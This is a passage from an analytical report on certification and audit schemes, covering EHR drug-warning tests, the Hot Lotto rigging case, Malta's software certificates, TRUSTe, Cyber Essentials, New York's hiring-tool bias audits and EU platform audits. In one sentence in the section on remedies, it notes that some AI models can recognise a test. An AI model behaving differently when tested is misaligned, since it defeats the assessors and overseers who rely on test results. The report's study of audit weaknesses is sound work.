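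Leapfrog has made the test hard to game. Each hospital receives a slightly different set of questions, drawn at random from a larger pool, and has to finish within six hours. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) explains that some of the prescriptions are harmless, so a hospital cannot do well if its software warns about every prescription. Hospitals still run the test and record the results themselves, which leaves some room for dishonesty.

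Classen and colleagues found that the average score on the test rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. The number of hospitals taking it grew from 157 to 1,812, so some of the rise may be due to the change in which hospitals were tested. They also cite an earlier study in which hospitals with higher scores had fewer preventable drug injuries, which is some evidence that the test measures something that matters to patients.

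*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) used the Leapfrog test to evaluate a database that generates drug warnings, both before and after hospitals installed it. The database scored 94% with every warning switched on, while hospitals using it averaged 65.7% in 2018, with scores ranging from 24.2% to 100%. For prescriptions that could kill a patient, the database scored 100% and the hospitals averaged 81.2%.

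Two of the researchers work for the company that sells the database, and the result favors the company by putting the blame on its customers' settings. Some hospitals may also have had good reasons to switch off warnings, since doctors who see too many start to ignore them, but that is a weak excuse for the fatal prescriptions. Anyone relying on a certificate for the product as supplied would have expected nearly all of these warnings to appear.

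### The lottery computer

Hot Lotto, a game run by a group of US state lotteries, picked its winning numbers by computer instead of drawing numbered balls, as the prosecutor Rob Sand explained to A&E (2022). In December 2010, someone in Iowa bought a ticket that won about $16 million. The lottery became suspicious and never paid. Investigators identified the buyer as Eddie Tipton, the information security director of the association that ran the game. Iowa law barred him from playing. Iowa State University's *Hot Lotto scandal prompts security changes* reported that lottery officials tightened security in response to the allegations.

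An Iowa court convicted Tipton on circumstantial evidence before anyone could show how he had rigged the lottery, and his lawyer insisted that nothing proved he had tampered with the computers. According to Sophos' *Forensics uncover how brothers rigged the lottery* (2016), investigators knew of malicious code that deleted itself after use. They then recovered a computer that had drawn the numbers for a suspicious 2007 jackpot in Wisconsin, which the lottery had paid to a friend of Tipton and his brother.

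According to an investigator's statement described in the ABA Journal, the Wisconsin machine contained code that, on three days of the year, chose numbers by a method Tipton knew. Somebody installed this code after an outside security firm had audited the machine. Tipton later pleaded guilty, and The Gazette reported that he was sentenced to up to 25 years for rigging draws in several states.

If the investigator was right, the auditors examined a machine that had not been rigged and the lottery used a different one, so a more thorough audit would not have prevented the fraud. The lottery needed a way to check, before each draw, that the software was still the version the auditors had approved.

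Ordinary tests would probably have missed the code even if it had been there during the audit. An assessor who tested the machine on 30 random days of the year would have had a 23% chance of including one of the three dates. Even then, the numbers might have looked random to anyone who did not know Tipton's method. Setting the computer's clock to every date in turn could still miss code that also depended on the time of day or some other condition.

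### Which remedy for which failure

Scheme owners can keep the test questions secret, have someone read the source code, or sample the software in use. How well each works depends on what went wrong.

| Failure | Secret tests | Source review | Field sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirements or checks leave out the real danger, as with the health apps | Little help unless testers can look beyond the list | Helps if reviewers can report any serious flaw | May reveal harm, but only after release |
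| The developer knows the test, as with the 16 drugs | Very effective | Effective, since typed-in answers are easy to spot | Effective only with new questions |
| The software behaves differently outside the test, as with Hot Lotto | Weak if the trigger is rare | Effective for code present at the time, useless for later changes | Effective if someone compares the installed version with the approved one |

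Secret tests can be fair to developers. Leapfrog tells hospitals which kinds of dangerous prescriptions it will include and varies only the examples. ONC could have told vendors that their software must handle every RxNorm code without revealing which drugs the test would use. But the laboratory has to replace questions regularly, because vendors can remember a test they have taken.

Source review requires scarce experts and full access to the code. California's teams found serious flaws in three systems within two months, but the assessors who missed EUCLEAK also had the source code. Reviewers can also build the program from the code they have read and calculate its digital fingerprint, a short string that changes if anyone alters the program. An inspector can later compare this with the fingerprint of the program on a machine in use. The inspector should be independent of the people who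 maintain the machine, because the culprit in the lottery case was the security director.

A fingerprint does not help when the approved program can recognise a test, as some AI models can, or when a hospital chooses poor settings. Inspectors therefore also need to test how the product behaves in use.

Field samples also have to be large enough for their purpose. Under ONC's old 2% rule, if certifiers drew a fresh sample each year, a given product had about a 10% chance of being checked at least once in five years. A cheating vendor might well have accepted those odds. Small samples are better for estimating how common violations are across the whole scheme, provided the certifier publishes the results.

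Missing requirements are the hardest failure to fix, because an assessor can apply all three remedies to an incomplete list of requirements and still miss the danger. California addressed this by telling its attackers to compromise the voting systems in any way they could. A certifier could reserve part of every assessment for such open-ended testing, and add any new type of flaw it finds to the requirements for the next applicant.

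## Getting developers to apply: Malta, TRUSTe and Cyber Essentials

A voluntary certification scheme with honest assessors and good tests can still achieve little if hardly anyone applies or the wrong firms do. Malta built a state certification system for blockchain software and later extended it to AI, but it seems to have issued very few certificates. TRUSTe, an American company that sold privacy seals to websites, had plenty of customers, but the sites it certified were more likely than other sites to be untrustworthy. The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme has attracted far more applicants than Malta's scheme, partly because the government requires some of its suppliers to be certified.

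### Malta's certificate for blockchain software

In 2018 Malta set out to become a centre for blockchain companies. A blockchain is a record of transactions shared by many computers, which makes it very hard to alter secretly. The *Malta Digital Innovation Authority Act* (Parliament of Malta, 2018) created a regulator, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA). The *Innovative Technology Arrangements and Services Act* (Parliament of Malta, 2018) allowed the MDIA to certify blockchain systems and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. According to MaltaToday's *DELTA Summit*, Stephen McCarthy, who then ran the MDIA, said its role was to ensure that software was "in line with what it promises to do".

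A developer first wrote a blueprint describing the software's purpose, design and limitations and the parts the certificate should cover. According to MDIA's *Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2018), a consultation draft, MDIA then examined the blueprint and checked the reputation of the applicant, its managers and its main shareholders. If satisfied, MDIA sent a letter of intent stating the type of audit it wanted and any problems the developer had to fix.

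The developer then chose and paid a systems auditor from MDIA's register. MDIA had to confirm that the auditor was competent to examine that system before the work could start. The auditor had three months to report. MDIA read the report, checked whether the developer had dealt with the problems in the letter, and decided whether to issue a certificate.

A system that was not yet live, or had been live for less than six months, needed a Type 1 audit. A Type 2 audit followed about six months after launch, and then one every year. A system that had already run for six months went straight to a Type 2 audit. These terms mean much the same as they do for SOC 2 reports. The certificate lasted two years.

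On paper, this scheme was more careful than many of the older ones. MDIA required developers to get approval before making some important changes and to give notice of others, and it proposed fines of up to €10,000 for changes made without the required approval. It could suspend a certificate if the system had not launched within a year. The developer also had to explain the system to users in plain English, and if the explanation and the code conflicted, the explanation prevailed. That rule could be more useful than the certificate to someone who loses money because a smart contract doesn't do what its developer described.

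The Maltese scheme's main weakness, which Common Criteria shared, was that the developer wrote the blueprint that the auditor checked the software against. Software could therefore pass even if its blueprint was flawed. MDIA's requirements on money laundering, data protection and consumer rights reduced this problem but did not remove it.

### What the certificate cost and who needed it

MDIA proposed to charge €2,000 with the application, €3,000 with the first audit report, €40,000 for the certificate and €3,000 to process each later audit report. A new system with two follow-up audits would have cost its developer €51,000 over two years, before paying the auditor. Renewing the certificate after two years would cost another €40,000. MDIA said it was considering rebates for start-ups. *Voluntary Certification*, by the Maltese law firm Gonzi & Associates, lists the same initial fees as payable.

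To be certified, each system also needed a registered technical administrator, with built-in power to step in if a user suffered a serious loss or the system broke the law. Many blockchain systems are designed so that nobody has such power. MDIA recognised the problem and proposed certifying systems without this function if their developers could justify leaving it out and both the certificate and the terms of service disclosed its absence. It also planned to offer conditional certificates, with deadlines for meeting the remaining requirements, to open blockchains and systems already in operation.

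Developers also had to keep a "forensic node", which recorded the system's activity in real time so that investigators could reconstruct events. MaltaCEOs' *How MDIA's certification can give you peace of mind about your technology* explains that a developer who could not build one had to find another way to keep tamper-proof records in Malta. The requirement was sensible because an auditor who visits once a year can miss a great deal, but it added an expense that uncertified competitors avoided.

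In return, the developer received legal recognition and a government stamp. No law required customers to ask for the certificate, and a foreign customer might never have heard of MDIA. A blockchain start-up with €51,000 to spend could reasonably have hired a security firm to attack its code instead.

### How many certificates did Malta issue?

MDIA does not appear to have published a total. There is none in its *Annual Report 2022* or its *Annual Report & Financial Statements* for 2025. The 2018 guidelines included a promise of a public register of certified systems, but *Recognitions*, MDIA's web page on the approvals now on offer, lists none.

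MDIA's accounts give a rough upper limit on how many certificates were paid for in 2021 and 2022. It earned €108,500 from its own operations in 2021 and €20,000 in 2022. At the full price of €45,000 for a first certificate, that would cover at most two in 2021 and none in 2022. The true numbers could be lower, because MDIA also charged for other things, such as registering auditors, or higher if it gave large discounts. The calculation doesn't cover 2019, 2020 or the years after 2022.

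Over the same two years, the government gave MDIA subsidies of €2.15 million and €2.4 million. In 2022, less than 1% of MDIA's revenue came from its own operations. A regulator does not have to cover its own costs, but a busy certification scheme would probably have brought in more fees.

The number of auditors also fell. MDIA first accredited four firms, including KPMG and PwC, and later announced a fifth, Fact Technologies. In 2021 BDO Malta described itself as the only firm from the original group to have its registration reconfirmed. MDIA's *System Auditors* now lists only RNG Labs International. Under the 2018 proposals, an auditor would have paid at least €22,500 to register for the first two years, which makes little sense for a firm without clients. Applicants now have no choice of auditor, and MDIA would find it hard to strike off its only one.

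People often confuse these certificates with Malta's crypto licences. The Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) licenses businesses that issue or deal in virtual financial assets. MaltaToday's *Malta's cryptocurrency flop* reported that 70% of firms had given up on getting licensed, and the MFSA pointed out in reply that MDIA, not the MFSA, certifies the underlying technology. The 70% therefore refers to firms that gave up on licences, not certificates.

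The licences still help to explain the low demand. According to BDO, licence applicants needed a systems audit, while the MDIA certificate remained voluntary. A crypto company could therefore satisfy its regulator with the audit alone. Many of the most likely customers were also leaving the country or closing, so Malta's experience cannot show how the same scheme would have done in a healthier market.

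### From blockchain to AI, and from certificates to levels

In 2020 a legal notice let MDIA certify other software used in risky or critical settings, where failure might kill people, damage their rights or destroy property. MDIA also offered a state-run AI certification programme years before most governments had begun to design one.

The wider scope gave developers no new reason to apply. By 2022 MDIA was working mostly on other ways of promoting technology. Its spending on AI rose from about €90,000 in 2021 to €3.1 million in 2022, largely on public projects, grants and scholarships. The government funded six AI pilots that year in areas such as health, traffic and energy. If certification had been a condition of that money, MDIA would have had six applicants and gained some experience of assessing AI, but it would also have been both sponsor and certifier of the same projects.

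In its 2022 report, MDIA explained that it wanted to work "with" innovative businesses instead of "against" them. It has since replaced the voluntary certificates with a four-level framework, described in its *Technology Assessment Recognition Framework*.

| Level | What the applicant undergoes | What MDIA awards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Self-assessment | Acknowledgement |
| 1 | Technology sandbox | Mark of credit |
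| 2 | Technology review | Mark of credit |
| 3 | Technology assurance | Certification |

Applicants choose what they want MDIA to assess and which level to apply for. The lower levels are a reasonable response to a €40,000 certificate that few people wanted, because a small firm can start cheaply and improve. An earlier self-assessment scheme for online shops, for example, had about 50 questions on cybersecurity and took a couple of hours. But shops could advertise the acknowledgement they received from a national authority, and a customer who sees the authority's name may not realise that the shop answered the questions itself.

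The sandbox is more demanding. MDIA says a developer can stay for up to four years, bringing its product into line with international standards in phases that each end with an independent technical assessment. In 2025 the sandbox had ten active applications. Two developers were continuing from earlier years, three finished, and five were seeking entry. Of those five, MDIA admitted two, one withdrew, and two were still under review at the end of the year.

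Those are small numbers for a national scheme, though Malta is a small country. Price cannot fully explain them. MDIA's *Administrative Fee Guidelines* (2023) set the framework's administrative fee at zero for 2023 and 2024, but applicants still had to pay their assessors. MDIA has not reported how many firms applied during those years or how many certificates it has issued at level 3, so outsiders cannot tell how much the waiver helped. It should publish both figures, which would help other governments planning similar schemes.

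### The argument for voluntary assurance

Joshua Ellul, a computer scientist who chaired the MDIA until May 2022, has made the most developed case for Malta's approach. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he and his colleagues argued that the state should offer assurance to any AI developer who wants it, and require it only in sectors and activities where the responsible authority thinks it necessary.

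The same program can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. An image classifier that sorts holiday photographs needs no certificate, but one that helps a surgeon might. The argument is therefore that the technology regulator, which knows how to examine software, should develop the assessment method, and the health regulator, which knows what happens when the software fails, should decide who must use it. Compulsory certification of all AI would put the same burden on both classifiers and might discourage people from making the photo sorter.

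MDIA gave the same explanation in its article for MaltaCEOs. It recommended that each sector's authority make the certificate compulsory where the risk justified it, and cited the MFSA and blockchain in finance as an example.

This account puts compulsion in the right place, but it depends on sector regulators choosing to require the certificate. They have their own procedures and little reason to send applicants to another agency. The MFSA, the obvious regulator to go first, did require an audit by a registered auditor, which is a partial success for Ellul's model, but the certificate itself remained voluntary. As a result, MDIA was offering an expensive certificate to firms that could operate without it. A government that adopts the model should get at least one sector regulator to commit to requiring the certificate before applications open.

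Kenneth Brincat, who succeeded McCarthy, told Camilleri Clarke in *Malta at the forefront of technology certification* that certification was not mandatory but that European policy might change this. MDIA is now Malta's lead authority under the EU's AI Act, a role backed by legal duties.

Singapore's labels for connected devices, such as cameras and smart locks, have attracted many more applicants. The country's Cyber Security Agency launched them in 2020 with four levels. The lower two rely mainly on the manufacturer's declarations, and the upper two add laboratory tests. Several hundred products carried a label within a few years. Singapore made the lowest level compulsory for home routers, so some manufacturers had to learn the process. It also agreed with Finland, Germany and later South Korea to recognise one another's labels, so manufacturers could use one assessment in larger markets.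 Both measures probably helped, but they came close together, so we cannot tell from the uptake figures how much each contributed. Singapore has been slower to impose requirements in AI, where its testing toolkit, AI Verify, is voluntary.

### TRUSTe and the wrong applicants

A scheme that does attract many applicants may appeal most to those the public trusts least. TRUSTe began in 1997 and let websites pay to display its seal if their privacy policies and practices met its rules. A shopper who had never heard of a site might take the seal as a reason to trust it, so the seal was most valuable to sites that shoppers would otherwise have avoided.

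The economist Benjamin Edelman tested whether this had happened, in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011). He recorded which of about half a million popular websites had a TRUSTe seal, then compared this with the sites' ratings from SiteAdvisor, a security company. SiteAdvisor used automated tools to download programs from each site and check them for spyware, and to give each site a new email address and see how much junk mail followed. Its ratings did not take TRUSTe certification into account.

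Of the sites TRUSTe certified, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the whole sample, so an untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely to hold the seal as a trustworthy one. If TRUSTe approved every applicant, untrustworthy sites must have applied about 2.2 times as often as trustworthy ones. If it approved 95% of the good applicants and only 60% of the bad ones, as in the example at the start of this report, the bad sites must have applied about 3.5 times as often. A certifier can therefore screen out some bad applicants and still issue a seal that should make a buyer slightly more suspicious.

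Only about 50 of the roughly 900 certified sites were untrustworthy, so the 5.4% could easily be off by a percentage point or so, but that is too little to explain the difference. A more serious concern is that sites with seals tend to offer more features, and a site that sells things, takes email addresses and offers downloads has more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests than a page of recipes. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only complex commercial sites, and the difference remained.

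SiteAdvisor did not test whether sites followed TRUSTe's rules. A site can send a lot of advertising and still have an accurate privacy policy that warns of it. TRUSTe may therefore have applied its rules correctly, which would make the seal a case of means-ends decoupling. TRUSTe would not have been careless, but its seal would still have failed to protect shoppers from spyware.

Edelman found better results for a rival seal, BBBOnline, whose sites were slightly more trustworthy than others. The seal came from the Better Business Bureaus, which handle complaints against American companies, and had stricter requirements than TRUSTe. Comparing two seals can't prove that strictness made the difference, because the bureaus may already have had better members. But the comparison suggests that a voluntary seal doesn't have to attract bad applicants, and that a scheme owner who loosens the requirements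 to win customers may attract a different kind of customer.

TRUSTe also failed to recheck sites as promised. In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement in which TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The commission alleged that between 2006 and early 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews of certified companies, while telling the public that it reviewed every company every year. TRUSTe replied that it had missed less than 10% of the reviews due.

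Even at that rate, most certified companies did get their review, so the lapses alone would not make the seal worthless. They also cannot explain Edelman's figures, because his ratings date from around the start of that period. But the lapses gave a company that meant to change its practices after getting the seal some chance of escaping review, and that chance is most useful to the companies a scheme should keep out.

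### Cyber Essentials and the government as customer

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to get ordinary organisations to take basic precautions against common internet attacks. The certificate covers five kinds of protection: firewalls, secure settings, control over who has access, defences against malware, and prompt updates. For the basic certificate, a firm answers a questionnaire, a senior person signs it and an outside assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests the firm's computers. Firms have to renew every year.

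From October 2014 the government required the certificate for some central government contracts, such as those that involved handling certain personal data. This gave suppliers a reason to apply that Maltese developers never had. A firm that wants a contract can compare the price of the basic certificate, a few hundred pounds for a small business, with the income it would lose without it.

Assessors now issue tens of thousands of certificates a year, far more than in Malta, but the UK has millions of businesses. In the government's 2024 survey of cybersecurity breaches, about 3% of businesses said they held the certificate, and 12% had heard of it. Ten years of government purchasing had led suppliers and some of their subcontractors to get certified, but had done little to persuade other businesses.

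When governments require a certificate, they also change what it reveals about a firm. In a voluntary scheme, the decision to apply can tell buyers something good about the firm, as with BBBOnline, or something bad, as with TRUSTe. When every bidder must have the certificate, careful and careless firms both apply, so the certificate is only as informative as the assessment. A questionnaire is a weak assessment if a careless firm can fill it in optimistically, so buyers of anything sensitive should ask for Cyber Essentials Plus.

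The most striking evidence for Cyber Essentials is the UK government's report that organisations with the scheme's controls in place make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. If the certificate caused all of that difference, it would be one of the most cost-effective measures in security.

But firms that choose to get certified may already have been careful. Suppose the certificate has no effect, but 80% of certified firms are careful, compared with 10% of the others. If careful firms make claims at a rate of 0.5% a year and careless ones at 5%, certified firms would make claims at a rate of 1.4% and the others at about 4.6%. The rate for certified firms would be 69% lower even though the certificate had no effect.

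I doubt that carefulness alone explains the whole 92% gap. Even if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless, the careless firms would have to make claims at more than 12 times the rate of the careful ones, which is possible but seems unlikely.

Other differences between the two groups may contribute. Small firms can get some cyber insurance with their certification, and may forget to claim on a policy they never asked for. Certified firms may also differ from the rest in size or line of business. The government could resolve much of this uncertainty by offering free certification to a random selection of small firms and comparing their later incidents with those of firms that were not selected.

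### Why a sound developer would apply

A developer applies when the certificate is worth more than it costs. Suppose a certificate would bring a careful, well-known developer €20,000 in extra profit and a careless, unknown one €50,000, because the unknown developer's customers have more doubts about it. If the certificate costs €30,000 and everyone passes, only the careless developer applies.

The scheme owner could instead cut the fee to €10,000 and make the test harder, so that careful developers pass 95% of the time and careless ones 15%. A careful developer would then pay €10,000 for an expected gain of €19,000. A careless one would expect to gain only €7,500, less than the fee, so it wouldn't apply. A low fee and a hard test together attract careful developers and deter careless ones, whereas Malta charged a high fee and TRUSTe set an easy test.

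Hard tests are expensive, so if the fee is low, somebody else usually has to pay. The Maltese government was already giving MDIA more than €2 million a year. Ten percent of that would have covered the authority's own charges for four new certificates a year and part of the cost of the audits. A subsidy is easiest to justify while a scheme is new and its certificate has no reputation, because the first applicants take a risk that benefits later ones.

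A large buyer that requires a certificate can do more than a subsidy to get developers to apply. If a developer needs the certificate to win a contract that would earn it €200,000, even a €45,000 fee is worth paying. But a careless developer with a 15% chance of passing can then expect to earn €30,000 by applying, so careless developers will also apply if the fee is lower than that, perhaps several times. A scheme owner who persuades a large buyer to require the certificate should therefore limit repeat attempts, keep a record of failures that every assessor can see, and budget for more re-checks.

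The most prominent AI companies may have the least to gain from a voluntary certificate, because customers already buy their models without one. A small company that sells a medical chatbot to hospitals has more reason to apply. So a voluntary scheme could certify dozens of minor products and never examine the models with the most dangerous abilities. Hospitals, banks and government departments could partly correct this by asking every supplier for the same certificate, including those they already know. These buyers have less influence over a developer that keeps its strongest model for its own use.

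Recognition of a certificate abroad matters more for AI models than for most products in Malta's scheme, because developers sell the same model in many countries. A small country that wants applicants should probably adopt a test that larger markets accept before writing its own.

Scheme owners should also find out early who is applying. They can publish the number of applications, refusals and withdrawals each year, which MDIA has not done. They can also pay an independent laboratory to run the same tests on certified and uncertified products, much as Edelman did with websites. If the certified products do worse, owners should make the test harder before looking for more applicants.

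## Making audits compulsory: hiring algorithms and online platforms

Voluntary schemes reach only the firms that apply, but a law can require every firm of a certain kind to commission an audit, whether or not it expects to benefit. Two recent laws do this for algorithms. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose staff, and the European Union's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms.

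### How New York's bias audits work

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or decide promotions must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. US regulators have long used a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, so they would have reason to question this tool. The auditor calculates ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two.

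When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This can miss bias in who gets interviewed. If an employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, two groups could have equal shares above the median but very different shares in the top 5%.

The law sets no passing score. According to the city's guide, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers do not have to take any specific action because of an audit's results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The city does not approve auditors. It only excludes those who work for the employer or the software vendor, helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company.

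### Why a missing audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for these documents in the autumn of 2023 as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement, so it doesn't follow that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same program and only one of them need an audit, because of how much weight each gave the score. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets the test,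 and applicants cannot see how much their score counted. Of the 26 firms that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

An employer with no visible audit may not use a covered tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may never have heard of the law. It may also be waiting for an auditor, hiding a bad result, or posting the report where nobody can find it. Only some of these are breaches. If only 14 of the 267 employers used a covered tool, all of them may have complied, but if 140 did, 90% of them had no audit that the students could find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the firms that comply but not those that don't.

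The city had warning of the problem. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on public comments on the draft rules and interviews with 16 people who worked with the audits. It reports that civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry groups wanted to keep the test, and the city kept it.

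Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A fine of $1,500 a day comes to at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a more expensive discrimination case. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

### What the published audits contain

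Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later gathered 116 audits and found that 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. The samples differ, but the findings are compatible because the 386 ratios came from 13 reports, about 30 in each, and the nine low ratios could be spread across most of them. The larger study also shows that many employers publish some unfavourable results.

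A low ratio may be due to chance. Suppose a tool has a 40% chance of selecting any given applicant, and one group has only 50 applicants. That group's ratio will fall below 0.8 about one time in ten, and an audit with 30 ratios has many chances to produce a low one.

Missing data is a bigger problem, since many applicants do not state their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.8, but also assesses 20 people whose sex is unknown. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40 / 120, or 33%, and the ratio would be 0.67. If it selected all 20 women instead, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues applied this reasoning to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They recognise that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group, so the 70% figure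 shows how uncertain the ratios are and does not estimate how many tools discriminate.

Some audits used test data instead of data from real applicants. The city allows this when an employer has too little data of its own, and sets no requirements for the test data. At least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Any tool would look fair in such an audit, because the scores have nothing to do with the tool.

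Auditors who wanted better data often struggled to get it. The law applies to the employer, but the vendor usually controls the software and much of the data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles. Others said that auditors still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city's rules forbid. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules leave auditors or standards bodies to decide how auditors get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect.

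### Who checked the employers?

The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, although applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know about. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the right department.

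City officials had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, though nobody had ruled on them and one company may account for several. The comptroller also found that officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

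The comptroller's method resembles the repeat readings in Gujarat, except that here an outside body re-checked the regulator's work. A legislature that makes audits compulsory should plan for such checks from the start. New York's check came more than two years after enforcement began.

### How the Digital Services Act differs

The Digital Services Act avoids several of these problems. The European Commission designates the platforms and search engines that the Act covers, so TikTok cannot decide for itself that it is exempt. Each must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must commission an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, such as handling reports of illegal content and assessing the risks its service poses to society.

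| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides which firms are covered | In practice, each employer | The European Commission |
| What the auditor examines | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Compliance with dozens of legal duties |
| The auditor's access | Not specified | All relevant data |
| Who hires the auditor | The employer or the vendor | The platform |
| Result | Ratios with no pass mark | An opinion on each duty |
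| Where the report goes | The employer's website | The Commission and the public |

The law has rules on auditors' independence. Their fees cannot depend on the result, for example, and they cannot sell the platform related services in the year before or after the audit. But the platform still chooses and pays its auditor, as most applicants do in voluntary schemes. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

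### What the auditors concluded

The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty, and one negative opinion makes the overall result negative. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments* reported that every service except Wikipedia received a negative result in the first round, published in late 2024. In the second round, KPMG counted 19 negative results among the 23 services that published reports.

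These results reveal very little, though they look severe, because a result that is nearly always negative is as uninformative as a certificate that everyone gets. If a platform had 60 audited duties and an independent 95% chance of passing each one, it would still have about a 95% chance of failing at least one.

The opinions on individual duties are more useful. KPMG found that the share of positive opinions rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second. Platforms may have improved, but the set of platforms also changed, and one critical auditor lost its client. Platforms most often failed in their duty to tell people promptly what had happened to their reports of illegal content and how to challenge the decision. In the second round, 43% of reports gave a negative opinion on that duty.

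A positive opinion can be weak evidence of compliance, because auditors often let the platform define what the law required. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY's criteria for Facebook repeated the text of the law and added management's own definitions of its terms where these were available. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, excluded opinions on legal interpretation. Common Criteria vendors have similar control over their security targets.

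Auditors also avoided the algorithms that decide what users see. EY had a legal right to YouTube's data, but said it gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements. Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks to society, not whether it had identified the right risks.

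### X and its two auditors

The social network X offers the best comparison between auditors and the regulator, because the Commission has completed part of its case against the company. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023. In July 2024 it issued preliminary findings that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users, its archive of advertisements was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers' access to data (Harneys, *EU Commission's preliminary findings*, 2024). On 5 December 2025 it found X in breach on all three counts and fined it €120 million. This was the first decision under the Act to find a platform in breach (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026).

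X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, finished its work in August 2024, six weeks after the preliminary findings, so its conclusions on those three matters could not have been an early warning. But it was tougher than its peers, and was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce risks to society. Albert reports that X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but failed to produce it. FTI also ran its own tests. In *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2024), it reported that X had described its tool for reporting illegal content as available only within the EU, but FTI's tests showed that the tool worked worldwide.

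The Commission's fine did not cover the duties on risk, so it neither confirms nor contradicts FTI's negative opinions on those duties. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations on them, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might disagree with FTI. X hired a different firm, BDO, for the second round of audits.

BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors, in many cases, not to give an opinion on a duty the Commission is already investigating. BDO withheld its opinion on ten provisions for this reason in *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025). Shortly after the report came out, the Commission found that X had breached Articles 25(1), 39 and 40(12), according to EU Reporter. All three were among the ten, so the second audit gave the public no opinion on whether X had complied with them.

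BDO said that the proceedings suggested X might not be complying, and that it had not seen enough of the Commission's reasons or criteria to design its tests. Holznagel, criticising the same practice in the first round, finds no basis for it in Article 37 and thinks audits matter most where a regulator already has doubts. I find his argument more convincing, because an auditor can open X's advertising archive, run some searches and report what is missing without the Commission's files.

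BDO gave 51 of the other 65 requirements a positive opinion, with or without comments. For the remaining 14, it checked only the design of X's processes, because X had reported no relevant cases in the ten months covered. One of these was the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It is surprising that a platform of X's size reported no such users. The reason may be how X defines "frequently", or X may have suspended them under its own rules instead.

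X was allowed to change auditors, and some audit laws require firms to do so regularly. But of the 19 services audited in both rounds, only X and one other changed auditors, and X replaced a critical auditor with one that could be expected to withhold its opinion on the most awkward questions.

In the first round, EY had also given no opinion on 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, and KPMG had given none on six in its audit of TikTok. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that both platforms had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, and that Facebook made it hard to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. The auditors had skipped the provisions on all of these matters. Audits have been more useful on duties the Commission was not investigating, where they provide a yearly survey that it would struggle to carry out alone.

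### The value of a forced public record

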